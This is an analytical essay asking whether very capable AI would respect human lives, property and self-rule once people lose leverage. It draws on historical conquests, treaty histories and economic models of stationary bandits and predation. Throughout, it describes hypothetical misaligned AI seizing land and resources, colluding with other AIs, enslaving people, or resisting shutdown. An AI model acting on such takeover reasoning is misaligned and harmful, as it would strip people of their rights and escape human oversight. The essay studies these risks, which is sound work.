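# How Stronger Parties Have Treated Weaker Ones, and What It Suggests About AI Respecting Human Rights

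## The question and where the argument comes from

Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how very capable AI systems would treat people. People currently hold most of the power. Companies own the computers that AI runs on, governments regulate and tax those companies, and an operator can usually switch off a system that misbehaves. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns a later situation in which AI no longer needs human labour or consent and nobody can force it to do anything. Would AI in that position still respect human rights, meaning that it would leave people their lives, their property and their power to govern themselves?

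No AI has yet been in that position, so people on both sides of the dispute look to history for comparable cases. In each case, a stronger party could take what a weaker party had and win any fight over it. Examples include empires and the peoples they conquered, and humans and hens.

A weaker party has *leverage* when it can give, withhold or destroy something, so that a stronger party would lose by taking from it. A landowner could easily bully the village's only mechanic out of his tools, but leaves him alone because the tractor will break down again at harvest. A stronger party shows *respect without need* when it honours a right even though breaking it would lose it nothing else it cares about. A walker on an empty road passes an orchard and takes no apples because they belong to someone else, though he knows that nobody would see and the owner would never miss one. The two can look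 alike from outside, since the mechanic keeps his tools and the orchard's owner keeps her apples. The mechanic learns which kind of respect he was getting only when the landowner buys a tractor that never breaks down. For the same reason, the most informative episodes in history are those in which a weaker party had leverage and then lost it.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Experts surveyed in spring for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expect slower progress. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance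 that before 2100 most of the panel will agree that AI outperforms high-performing professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. These milestones concern skill at work. People would still have leverage when a company reached one, and would lose it only once AI could also run and defend the power stations and factories it depends on.

### The Athenians at Melos

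The best-known early statement of the argument comes from a negotiation during the war between Athens and Sparta. Thucydides writes in *The Peloponnesian War* that in 416 BC Athens sent thirty-eight ships and more than three thousand soldiers against Melos, an island colony of Sparta that had at first stayed neutral. Before the attack, Athenian envoys proposed to leave right and wrong out of the discussion. They told the island's magistrates that questions of right arise only between equals in power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer ..."

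Because the Athenians refused to discuss justice, the Melians tried to show that fairness was in Athens' own interest. They argued that everyone benefits from being able to plead for fair treatment when in danger, and that Athens would want that protection if its empire fell. They also warned that every neutral city would see what happened to Melos and conclude that it was next. The Athenians replied that they would accept the risk to their empire and that neutral cities on the mainland did not worry them much. They were more worried about their own subjects, who believed that any city still independent had stayed so because it was strong and Athens was afraid of it, and who would see mercy toward a small island as weakness. The Athenians also claimed that men rule wherever they can by a law of nature, and that the Melians would do the same if they had the same power.

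The Melians refused to submit, and the Athenians laid siege. The city surrendered the following winter. The Athenians killed the grown men and enslaved the women and children.

People usually quote the line about the strong and the weak without the surrounding argument, which is more mixed. Athens first asked for tribute and obedience, and offered to let the Melians keep their land. The envoys also thought that sparing the island might encourage revolts elsewhere. Concern about onlookers therefore pushed Athens toward harshness, though many people expect onlookers to restrain the strong. Melos leaves open what Athens would have done if it had seen no risk in mercy. That matters for AI, because a sufficiently rich and powerful AI might lose very little by leaving people alone.

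The dialogue gives little support to the supposed law of nature. The envoys wanted a surrender, so they had a reason to call conquest inevitable. Thucydides was in exile during the talks, and he admits elsewhere in his history that he wrote speeches partly according to what he thought the occasion demanded.

### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, came to a similar conclusion from a theory of what justice is for. By justice he meant chiefly the rules of property and promise-keeping. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he argues that these rules arise only from their usefulness to the people who live under them. To show this, he imagines conditions in which the rules would be useless and finds that they lapse. Nobody claims to own air, because its supply is unlimited. If people cared about their neighbours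 as much as themselves, they would not need fences between their land. After a shipwreck, people take whatever they need to survive, and a decent man who falls among bandits takes the nearest sword, whoever owns it.

Hume then imagines a species living among us that can reason but is so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He argues that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice, because justice presupposes a society with some degree of equality and because using our power over them would never inconvenience us. They could own nothing against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Since they have no leverage, only moral concern protects them, which means caring about what happens to others for their own sake, whether or not they can repay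 or retaliate.

Hume thought animals were plainly in this situation, and he went on to two human cases. He says the superiority of Europeans over American Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing," and that the Europeans threw off every restraint of justice and even of humanity. The word "imagine" suggests that he thought the colonists were wrong about their position. The example also counts against the one reassuring part of his theory, because gentle treatment should have survived the loss of justice, but he reports that the Europeans abandoned both.

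Hume's other human example is women. In many nations, he writes, men have reduced women to something like slavery and denied them all property, and men who act together always have the physical strength to keep things that way. Yet he says women commonly break up this alliance and gain a share in the rights of society. He credits their charm, which is a dated explanation, but the example also fits a more general one. A stronger group keeps its advantage only while its members act together, and a weaker group with close ties to some of those members can sometimes divide them. The modern dispute depends partly on whether a large number of AI systems would act together against people.

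A little further on, Hume describes how justice spreads. Families join into a society, societies begin to deal with one another for mutual advantage, and the rules of justice cover more people as those dealings grow. He attributes this growth to usefulness. Someone hopeful about AI could also cite this passage, since humans and AI systems already have many dealings, but Hume gives no reason to expect the rules to keep protecting people whom the stronger party no longer finds useful.

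Hume's passage makes one claim about what the powerless are owed and another about how the powerful will behave. Most people who believe in human rights reject the first claim, because they think people have these rights however weak they are. They can still accept the second, as someone does who believes the Melians had a right to their city but expects Athens to take it anyway.

### What makes a boundary hold

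The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised the same issue about AI in an essay on how agents with different values should treat one another. He asks what makes agents respect boundaries. A boundary in his sense is any line between one agent's business and another's, such as a property line, a national border or a person's control over his own body. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In the world Yudkowsky describes, Carlsmith finds only two things that make agents respect boundaries, hard power and ethics. In that world, AI would have all of the hard power and none of the ethics, so nothing would stop it from crossing boundaries.

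Carlsmith questions this picture, and one of his thought experiments shows why having strange values and violating rights are separate matters. He imagines a sect whose main wish is to make paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal in writing on AI. Its members obey the law, trade honestly and are kind to their neighbours. They are also cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and in time they become more powerful than all other groups combined. Carlsmith stipulates that they go on respecting everybody's rights. Most of the resources of the future then go into paperclips, while other people live securely on holdings that are ample by today's standards. He would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but very different from one group killing the rest and taking their property. He grants that readers will wonder whether the sect would still behave well once it no longer needed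 other people. His stipulation sets that worry aside, but nobody can stipulate how AI will behave.

Hard power corresponds fairly closely to leverage, and ethics to moral concern. Leverage is broader than hard power, though, because a worker who can go on strike has leverage without having any force.

Institutions are a third candidate, and a disputed one. Courts and property law protect many people who could not defend themselves and whose neighbours care little about them. A retired widow keeps her house and savings even though younger and stronger people live all around her. Those who trust institutions say this is because the strong use the same rules in dealing with one another. Sceptics answer that courts rely on the police to enforce the law, so the law still depends on hard power, and whoever comes to hold that power can change it. Carlsmith, in a companion essay on the economist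 Robin Hanson, sides with the sceptics here. He doubts that the legal and social incentives that protect people would still bind AI systems that held most of the hard power. Even so, he is reluctant to dismiss the practical value of mutual restraint. It mostly benefits parties of broadly comparable strength, and he thinks humans and AI may well pass through crucial stages in which their strength is comparable.

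### The argument from precedent

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares draw on history in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Human societies, they write, give animals no legal protection beyond what suits human values and tastes. Nobody respected the property rights of the dodo, and until fairly recently people did not respect even the property of humans from other cultures. They also imagine a city whose founding laws give mice most of the property and control over all the big decisions. They predict that humans would end up with nearly all the power. The starting arrangement is so unstable, they argue, that one can foresee this outcome without knowing when or how it would happen.

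The mouse city example is a strong appeal to common sense. The point about other cultures is historical, and the phrase "until relatively recently" implies that something changed. What changed, and whether the same change would happen with an AI, are as relevant as the earlier thefts.

With its assumptions written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. When a stronger party has wanted what a weaker party had, and the weaker party lacked leverage, the stronger party has usually taken it.
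2. Where weaker parties have kept their rights, they have kept them through leverage or through the moral concern of the stronger party.
3. Very capable AI will be a stronger party, and humans will have little or no leverage over it.
4. Such AI will want things that humans own or need, such as land, energy and raw materials.
5. Such AI will have too little moral concern for humans to hold back.
6. AI will resemble earlier stronger parties in the respects that produced this record.
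7. So such AI will probably not leave humans their lives, their property and their self-rule.

None of the listed claims requires AI to hate anyone; it only has to want the land. History can directly support only the claims about what stronger parties did and what restrained them. The claims about what AI will want and care about rest on theories of how AI systems acquire their goals, particularly the expectation that AI will be misaligned, meaning that its goals will differ from those its makers or users intended. The conclusion also combines the rights to life, property and self-rule, which a conqueror can treat separately. Athens offered to let the Melians keep their lives and land if they gave up their independence, and an AI might likewise end human self-rule but leave people their lives and property.

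Yudkowsky and Soares accept the conclusion, since they expect humans to be too weak to enforce property rights and to have nothing to offer that would make them worth including in a treaty. Hanson, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), and Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, deny that leverage and moral concern are the only things that could protect people. They argue that a shared property system, in which strong and weak rely on the same ownership rules, could protect people even after their labour had lost its value. Matthew Barnett, who also favours bringing AI into human legal and economic systems, objects to the comparison with animals because animals cannot negotiate or make contracts. He looks instead to human groups of unequal strength, which have often traded when the stronger could have conquered. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questions the claim about moral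 concern. He argues that AI may well care slightly about weaker beings and that even very slight concern could be enough to spare them, although he has also put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about one in two.

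## When respecting a weaker party's rights pays

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2026) of the University of Mississippi builds an economic model that starts from nearly the same premises as Yudkowsky and Soares but reaches a milder conclusion. Thompson imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, that gives human welfare no weight. It wants to make as many paperclips as possible. This takes zinc, which people own, so the AI can either buy it or steal it. Thompson removes people's defences one at a time and works out how much the AI would steal after each loss.

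### Punishment and flight

At the start, a human government can still punish the AI by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. Stealing zinc leaves the AI better off than buying it if nobody reacts, but worse off if the government takes the zinc back and imposes a penalty. The AI therefore buys its zinc as long as it expects people to carry out the threat. They will do so only when the theft would hurt them more than carrying out the punishment would. Thompson accepts that people would let some thefts go, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would take too many resources.

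A penalty can only hurt an AI that isn't too much stronger than people. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard theory of war to AI of roughly human power and expects bargains between such AI and people to be fragile. In this theory, fighting destroys things that both sides want, so both would gain by agreeing on a division that reflects their strength. But if one side is growing stronger, it will be able to demand a larger share later, so the other side has little reason to trust its promises now. Goldstein leaves out AI that is vastly stronger than people because it would lose little by fighting them, much like a person stepping on an anthill.

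Thompson then considers that stronger AI. Nobody can punish it, but it has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area, and people can move some of their zinc production between areas. An AI that takes everything gets a large haul once and then loses its producers. A patient one will "skim" instead, taking little enough that people stay. This protects people only if some rival takes less, and Thompson assumes that one will, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder. People must also be able to take their wealth with them, which is easier for an engineer than for a farmer.

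Thompson mentions that the AIs might collude, as human rulers have in a similar position. In early seventeenth-century Russia, large landowners lured peasants away from smaller landowners, who petitioned the tsar to stop it. The law code of 1649 abolished the time limit for recovering runaways, so a peasant who fled could never count on being safe from his old master.

### The bandit who settles down

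Thompson argues that an AI would hold back even if it ruled alone, so that people could neither punish it nor leave. His reason comes from the economist Mancur Olson.

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asks why most large societies have avoided anarchy, and finds an answer in 1920s China. Warlords controlled much of the country, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for suppressing bandits and defeated the large roving army of a bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them every year and a bandit would soon have moved on.

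Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. People who expect raids stop producing things worth stealing, and both they and the bandits end up poor. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more over time by taking only part of what people produce, because they then keep producing. He gains what Olson calls an encompassing interest, a stake in the future output of the people he rules. If he collects a third of any rise in their income, he will pay for roads and policing as long as the last dollar he spends raises that income by at least three dollars. He also has a reason to forbid murder, because it reduces his tax revenue.

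Olson compares this ruler to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle, and contrasts him with a wolf hunting elk. The comparison suits his argument but is not very reassuring, since ranchers also send cattle to slaughter and sell the herd when another use of the land pays better. Olson's settled bandit acts out of self-interest, raising taxes until any further increase would bring in less money. If he expects to lose power soon, he confiscates any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield before then.

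Some secure rulers have not behaved like careful owners. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats the settled bandit as something close to a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Both held power for decades and pursued policies that starved millions of the people whose work supported the state. Thompson avoids this objection by assuming that his AI pursues its goal efficiently. It is a separate question whether a real AI would want zinc or anything else people produce.

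### The price of taking everything

Thompson turns Olson's idea into a condition that a reader can check by hand. In it, S is the AI's first haul if it takes everything, and s is the smaller haul it gets in each later period, when people have lost the means or the will to produce much. T is what it collects in each period if it only taxes, and d is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it puts on the next period relative to the current one. If d is 0.9, ten tonnes of zinc next year are worth as much to the AI as nine tonnes now.

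An AI that taxes forever collects T now, then T again with weight d, then T with weight d², and so on. The sum is T/(1 − d). An AI that takes everything gets S at once and s in each later period, which adds up to S + ds/(1 − d). Taxing is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up today by taxing instead of taking everything. The left-hand side is the drop from the amount it would take the first time to the amount it would take each later time, weighted by how much it cares about the next period.

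Suppose S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5. The condition becomes 95d ≥ 70, so taxing pays more if d is at least about 0.74. An AI with d = 0.9 values taxing at 300 and taking everything at 145, so it taxes. With d = 0.5, it values taxing at 60 and taking everything at 105, so it takes everything.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He also warns against some researchers' proposal to build AI that cares only about the near future. They hope it will have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off, but if it became powerful anyway, it would have more reason to take everything at once.

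But a long life does not guarantee a high d. An AI that could double its stock of machines every year by investing what it seized would value a tonne of zinc today as much as two tonnes next year. Its d would be 0.5, even if it expected to live forever. An AI that feared losing its territory to a rival would also discount the future, as Olson's insecure rulers do.

The later haul matters even more than patience. The figure of 5 is based on the assumption that little is left to take once people stop working, but people also occupy land that a stronger party can use without them. In the table, S stays at 100 and T at 30 while s rises.

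| Later haul per period (s) | Lowest d at which taxing wins | Value of taking everything at d = 0.9 | Value of taxing at d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 145 | 300 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 280 | 300 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 325 | 300 |
| 40 | none below 1 | 460 | 300 |

If s is 40, the condition becomes 60d ≥ 70, which no d below 1 satisfies. Taking everything now yields the AI more in every period, 100 instead of 30 in the first and 40 instead of 30 in each later one. Patience makes things worse for people here, because a patient AI gives more weight to the later periods, when it does better without people.

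Thompson excludes this case by assuming that T is larger than s. That is reasonable for zinc that only human miners can dig up, but much less so for a field or a river that the AI's own machines could use. He concludes that full predation occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. But when s exceeds T, a patient AI will also take everything.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives a historical example of a high s. He argues that Europeans who reached the Americas could not always make themselves richer by trading peacefully and leaving people their land, because the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more than the land they lived on. He expects the same with sunlight. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, but an AI that captured the rest would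 still gain slightly by capturing Earth's share. Because that share is so small, an AI with the slight concern for people that Christiano thinks possible could spare them while giving up very little, but Thompson's AI has no such concern.

### Whether human work would stay worth taxing

Thompson's case for a high T depends on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because each hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. Thompson expects a superintelligence to leave zinc production to people for the same reason, since its computing power would be worth more in other uses, such as designing spacecraft.

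The principle is sound, but Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that it is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy food. He argues that AI able to replace human workers at every task would add enormously to the supply of labour while land and energy stayed scarce, so the value of an extra worker may fall. New technology could keep wages up for many years, but he expects innovation to slow as it approaches physical limits. He guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of dropping below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. Barnett adds that people could still live well on dividends, state benefits or charity. However, nobody can enforce a claim to a dividend under Thompson's lone ruler.

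The world uses about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels on that much land would supply perhaps 10 to 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run about ten large AI chips day and night. By this rough estimate, an AI that wanted nothing but computing power would gain from keeping a person fed only if that person's work was worth more to it than the work of ten chips. Today it often would be, because chips cannot yet fix a roof or run a power station on their own.

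In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages. He models an economy where computing power keeps growing and computers could do all useful work if they had enough of it. Everything essential to growth is eventually automated, though people may keep some inessential jobs, perhaps in crafts or hospitality. Wages stay above zero because a person who does a task frees up computers for something else. They also have a ceiling, since no employer will pay a person more than a computer would cost for the same job. Restrepo expects people to earn more on average than they did before such AI existed.

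Labour's share of total income nevertheless falls towards zero in his model. He puts the computing power of a human brain at up to 10^18 operations per second, and cites an estimate that the economy could eventually reach 10^54. Ten billion brains would then supply about one part in 10^26 of the total. His model also assumes a competitive market in which employers pay workers for what they add. Unlike Barnett's, it has no fixed supply of land that people and machines must share.

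Together, the two models suggest that s would rise relative to T. The cost of replacing people with computers limits what an AI could collect by taxing their work, however large the rest of the economy becomes. But the value of the land and energy people use could keep rising as more machines compete for it. A ruler that does better by taxing people at first might therefore do better without them later, even if they worked as hard as ever. Something similar happened to horses, an example Yudkowsky also mentions. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. They could still pull a plough, but farmers with tractors had better uses for the hay and pasture.

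How soon people would reach that point depends partly on how long they keep physical jobs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) amends Restrepo's model to reflect an old observation in robotics, that mathematics is comparatively easy for machines while walking and handling objects are hard. The paper shows that people could keep essential physical jobs, and a real share of income, for a long time if automating those jobs takes enough computing power. They would keep them indefinitely only if computers could never do the work or if computing power stopped growing. The cost of automating mental work is falling quickly. A September 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* is that the price of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Those tests do not measure physical work, so they do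 not settle how long people will keep the physical jobs.

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate, rather than because ants have nothing to offer or because people could simply take it if they did. Ants could do plenty of useful jobs, such as cleaning places people can't reach, but nobody can explain the job to them or agree on a price. People and AI can talk to each other, so that obstacle would be absent, which weakens the common objection that AI would no more trade with people than people do with ants. A large gap in ability need not prevent trade, but the weaker party's work may still be worth less than the land it lives on.

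Thompson also considers an AI that is self-sufficient and has no use for anything people own, but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, though it is hard to see what they could pay with.

### Refusing to produce

Thompson's last case also removes the AI's interest in the future. The AI has one chance to take what people have, perhaps because several AIs have weak claims to the same territory and none can count on holding it. People respond by making only what they need to survive. With almost nothing to steal, the AI can ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they have yet to make. If a delivery is worth 50 to the AI and its next best activity is worth 40, paying in advance makes sense as long as it values later delivery at least 80 percent as much as immediate delivery. People then receive the full price, which is better for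 them than living under the taxing ruler, although Thompson describes human welfare as getting worse from case to case.

He takes this idea from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007), which uses the accounts of about 20 European travellers to study nineteenth-century trade in the interior of what is now Angola and its neighbours. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, came from the coast to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns and could leave with whatever they stole, while the villages stayed where they were, so a village with a full storehouse risked being raided.

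Many villages kept little in store and took goods on credit. A caravan handed over cloth, tobacco or alcohol, and the villagers then hunted elephants or tapped rubber to repay it, sometimes taking months or years. They soon used up what they had received, so the caravan could not easily take it back. A trader who was owed ivory needed the villagers alive and well to deliver it, so he had a reason to keep other caravans from robbing them. Villages with wealth they could not hide, such as livestock, asked for tribute before they would trade, and what patient traders paid helped make up for what impatient ones stole.

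Leeson's evidence also shows where this protection failed. Villagers could protect rubber by leaving it in the forest, but credit did little against traders who wanted slaves, because they could seize the villagers themselves. Travellers rarely mention such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were the main export. Mentions become common as ivory, wax and rubber replaced slaves after Portugal banned the slave trade from Angola in 1836. Leeson reads the timing as support for his explanation, though some slave trading continued illegally.

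Land is more like the slaves than the rubber, because it can be seized without anyone having to produce it first. Thompson assumes that an AI would gain less by stealing from people who live at subsistence level than by ignoring them, which again leaves out the value of their land. Refusing to work is also a poor defence against a ruler that can supervise people and force them to work. The caravans had little opportunity to do that because they moved on, but a superintelligence might be able to. Thompson accepts that a ruler with an encompassing interest might enslave people, and argues that it would feed them, educate them and give them medical care if doing so raised their output. That would protect their lives while they were productive, but they would have no property or self-rule.

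### Treaties that depended on a balance

The history of frontier treaties is a partial test of this reasoning. If leverage sustains a weaker party's rights, those rights should weaken when that party loses its leverage.

Spain spent nearly a century trying to conquer the Mapuche of southern Chile. An uprising that began in 1598 destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River, and in 1641 the two sides made peace at Quillín. The Mapuche kept their territory, and the river became the frontier. According to Americas Quarterly, they were the only Indigenous group that the Spanish crown officially recognized as an independent people. This is open to dispute, since Mapuche leaders swore allegiance to the king in the agreement, but in practice the Mapuche went on governing themselves for more than two centuries.

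Spain had good reasons to keep the peace. The Mapuche had shown that they could win, and Spain feared that they would ally with its European enemies. A Dutch landing at Valdivia in 1643 reinforced that fear. The two sides repeatedly renewed the terms at large assemblies called *parlamentos*, most often in the decades before Chile's independence. Raids and wars still broke out between them.

Independence in 1818 removed several of these reasons. Chile's new leaders had less to fear from a rival empire, and they saw many Mapuche as enemies for having fought for the king. The republic nevertheless negotiated a treaty at Tapihue in 1825, when it was still poor and unstable. Its army began to advance in 1861, but diplomacy continued. *El ciclo táctico diplomático chileno-wenteche (arribano) de 1864-1867* (Perucci González, 2024) studies negotiations between Chile and one of the main Mapuche groups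 just before the state annexed the land around the Malleco River. Railways and repeating rifles made the later campaigns much cheaper. The Argentine army invaded Mapuche territory on the other side of the Andes in the late 1870s, so people could no longer flee to safety across the mountains. The conquest was complete by 1883. Chile later confined the Mapuche to reserves covering roughly a twentieth of their former land.

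The Mapuche's loss of leverage fits this sequence, but the stronger party's aims changed too. Spain's empire could include peoples who lived under their own laws. The republic's leaders wanted one law throughout the country, and saw Mapuche self-rule as a defect in the state even before they had the means to end it. Demand for farmland grew later in the century. The loss of leverage is therefore a better explanation of how Chile was able to conquer the Mapuche than of why it wanted to.

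The Haudenosaunee, whom the English called the Iroquois, had a different kind of leverage. Their confederacy of five and later six nations lived south of Lake Ontario, between the British and French colonies. In 1701 they promised the French that they would stay neutral in wars between the two empires, and that summer they also signed a deed placing western hunting grounds under English protection. Each empire then had a reason to send them gifts and respect their land, for fear of driving them to the other side. Peter Wraxall, New York's secretary for Indian affairs, wrote in the 1750s that preserving the balance between the British and the French was the ruling principle of Indian politics.

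That balance ended when the French surrendered Montreal in 1760. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, soon cut the gifts and the supply of gunpowder, which he saw as bribes Britain no longer needed to pay. Many Seneca, the westernmost nation of the confederacy, joined a wider Indigenous war against the British in 1763. Britain then recalled Amherst, resumed the gifts and forbade settlement beyond a line along the Appalachians. The ability to fight still won Indigenous nations some respect after Britain's rivalry with France there had ended.

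In the American Revolution the rivals were Britain and the United States, and the confederacy split between them. An American army burned about forty of its towns in 1779. In the peace of 1783, Britain gave the United States its claim to the region without mentioning the people who lived there, many of whom had fought for Britain. The next year American commissioners treated the confederacy as a conquered enemy and held hostages while they negotiated, even though the Oneida and many Tuscarora had fought for the Americans. The resulting treaty did promise the Oneida their own land.

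In both cases the stronger party honoured some rights for generations, but it had a reason to do so throughout that time, and its conduct changed when the reason weakened. In their study of the United States, Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney similarly link the turn from trading to raiding with changes in the cost of fighting. Some people in Madrid and London may have cared about promises, but we cannot tell from the years when those rights were honoured how much such people would have achieved without the help of self-interest.

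### Votes for workers, property for wives

Some weaker groups have kept their rights after the pressure that won them had passed. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, offers an explanation for voting rights. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can revolt only when a slump or a war has weakened the state. The elite could try to prevent a revolt by promising to share its wealth, but the poor know it will have no reason to keep the promise once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise believable, because the poor can then set taxes themselves even when they can't revolt.

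Acemoglu and Robinson point to Britain, where Parliament widened the vote in 1832 amid riots and fear of revolution, and again in 1867 and 1884. They also argue that where workers are a constant threat, the elite can make concessions year after year without giving up power, because the threat forces it to keep its promises. Their example is Germany, where the socialist movement was strong and permanent, and Bismarck's government gave workers sickness and old-age insurance but little control over the state.

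British workers kept their votes after the danger of revolution had faded, but the vote itself gave them new leverage, since a government that tried to take it away risked losing the next election. Their labour and military service also remained valuable to the state. Their case is therefore weak support for the hope that AI would respect human rights without needing to. Where a stronger group could safely remove the vote, it sometimes did. Black men in the American South had a federal constitutional right to vote throughout this period, but after the last federal troops stopped protecting Reconstruction governments there in 1877, white Southerners used violence, and later new state constitutions, to keep them from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904.

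Legislatures that only men could elect gave married women in Britain and the United States property rights, even though wives posed no threat of revolution. Under common law, a husband had controlled most of his wife's property and owned whatever she earned. American states began to change this before 1850, and Britain passed its main acts in 1870 and 1882.

Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt, in *Women's Liberation: What's in It for Men?* (2009), argue that each man gained from power over his own wife but lost when other men had the same power over his daughters. He also wanted his grandchildren to be well educated, and in the model mothers put more weight on children's welfare than fathers do, so children get more education when wives have a say. As new technology made education more valuable, a man's concern for his daughters and grandchildren began to outweigh his wish to control his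 wife. Doepke and Tertilt note that schooling was rising and birth rates were falling when the reforms came, as their explanation would predict.

Wives therefore had some leverage, in the sense that they had something valuable to give, but it worked more through family ties and a changing economy than through any threat they could make. An AI ruler would have no human daughters to worry about, and if it did not need educated workers, it would gain nothing from better schooling. Doepke and Tertilt's explanation also leaves room for moral concern. John Stuart Mill supported the property bill in Parliament in 1868 on grounds of justice, and he may have persuaded some members who had not thought about their daughters. Because many of the men who passed the reforms also stood to gain from them, we cannot tell from their votes what they would have done for women whose freedom did not benefit them.

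## How treaties with Indigenous nations in the United States were made and broken

Between 1778 and 1871 the United States made about 370 treaties with Indigenous nations, many of them to acquire land. They are good evidence of how a stronger party behaves because they are in writing, so historians can compare what the government promised with what it did. Historians can also trace how the government treated a nation as that nation lost the power to fight back.

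The National Archives, in *American Indian Treaties*, counts 377 treaties negotiated between 1774 and 1871, and the National Library of Medicine, in *1868*, counts 367 that the Senate ratified. The government could also go back on a treaty it had negotiated by not ratifying it. In 1851 and 1852, federal commissioners signed 18 treaties with Native groups in California, who gave up most of their land in return for reservations. The Senate rejected all 18 in a secret session, and settlers took the promised reservations too.

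### Why the government bargained

After the Revolution, American officials claimed Native land by right of conquest, as they did with the Haudenosaunee in 1784, but they lacked the means to enforce the claim. According to the legal history in *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, Congress was so short of money in June 1786 that it had to borrow 16 dollars to pay a Native delegation. Congress also had no standing army, and Native nations could still get guns from the British and the Spanish. Henry Knox, the secretary of war, wrote in 1787 that the country's finances left it unable to fight Native nations with any prospect of success. In 1791, an alliance of nations in the Ohio country killed more than 600 American soldiers in one morning.

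By 1783, George Washington had concluded that the government should buy Native land rather than fight for it. An Indian war could win nothing but land, he wrote, and "this can be had by purchase at less expence." Henry Knox favored purchase on principle as well, because he believed that Native nations owned their land as its first occupants, and that taking it without their consent, except in a just war, would violate natural law and disgrace the country. Since buying was also cheaper than war, the government had not yet had to spend more to follow his principles.

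Neither Washington nor Knox expected to keep the treaty promises for long, so even a promise of permanent yearly payments seemed inexpensive. Washington thought advancing settlement would drive Native people away as it drove off wolves, and Knox predicted that there would soon be none left east of the Mississippi.

In a typical treaty, a nation gave up a tract of land and accepted the protection of the United States, which meant having no dealings with other powers. The United States drew a boundary around the land that remained, guaranteed it, promised to keep its own citizens out, and paid in goods, cash or a yearly sum. Later treaties often added ploughs, schools, blacksmiths or rations. A nation that ceded land lost the power to make laws there as well as ownership, because every cession moved the border of the United States. In an ordinary sale only ownership changes, so a farm in France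 remains under French law when an American buys it.

### Settlers first, treaties second

The United States had the most trouble keeping its promise to keep citizens off Native land. In 1786 Kentucky militiamen killed a Shawnee chief who met them peacefully, carrying an American flag and a copy of the treaty that protected his people. The army under General Josiah Harmar did evict settlers from treaty land, but more kept coming. In the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, Congress declared that it would never take Native land without consent except in "just and lawful wars", but the same law set out how that land would become new states.

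Part of the trouble was that the national government had little power over the states under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution. Several states claimed land as far as the Mississippi, and Knox blamed the states for much of the frontier violence. The Constitution of 1787 gave Congress authority over dealings with the tribes, and in 1790 Congress forbade anyone to buy Native land except through a federal treaty. The law stopped some fraudulent private sales, but it also left each nation with only one lawful buyer, so no competing bids could raise the price.

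From then on, the same sequence repeated at each new border. Settlers moved onto treaty land. Their cattle and hunting drove away the game, and fights broke out. The settlers could vote and their Native neighbours could not, so politicians demanded protection for the settlers. The government then sent commissioners to ask the nation to cede the land that settlers already held, and the nation sold it because it had little prospect of getting it back.

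In a private 1803 letter to William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory, Thomas Jefferson recommended letting influential Native men run up debts at government trading posts so that they would agree to sell land to pay them off. He also wrote that if any tribe were foolhardy enough to go to war, the United States should seize all its land and drive the tribe across the Mississippi as an example to the others.

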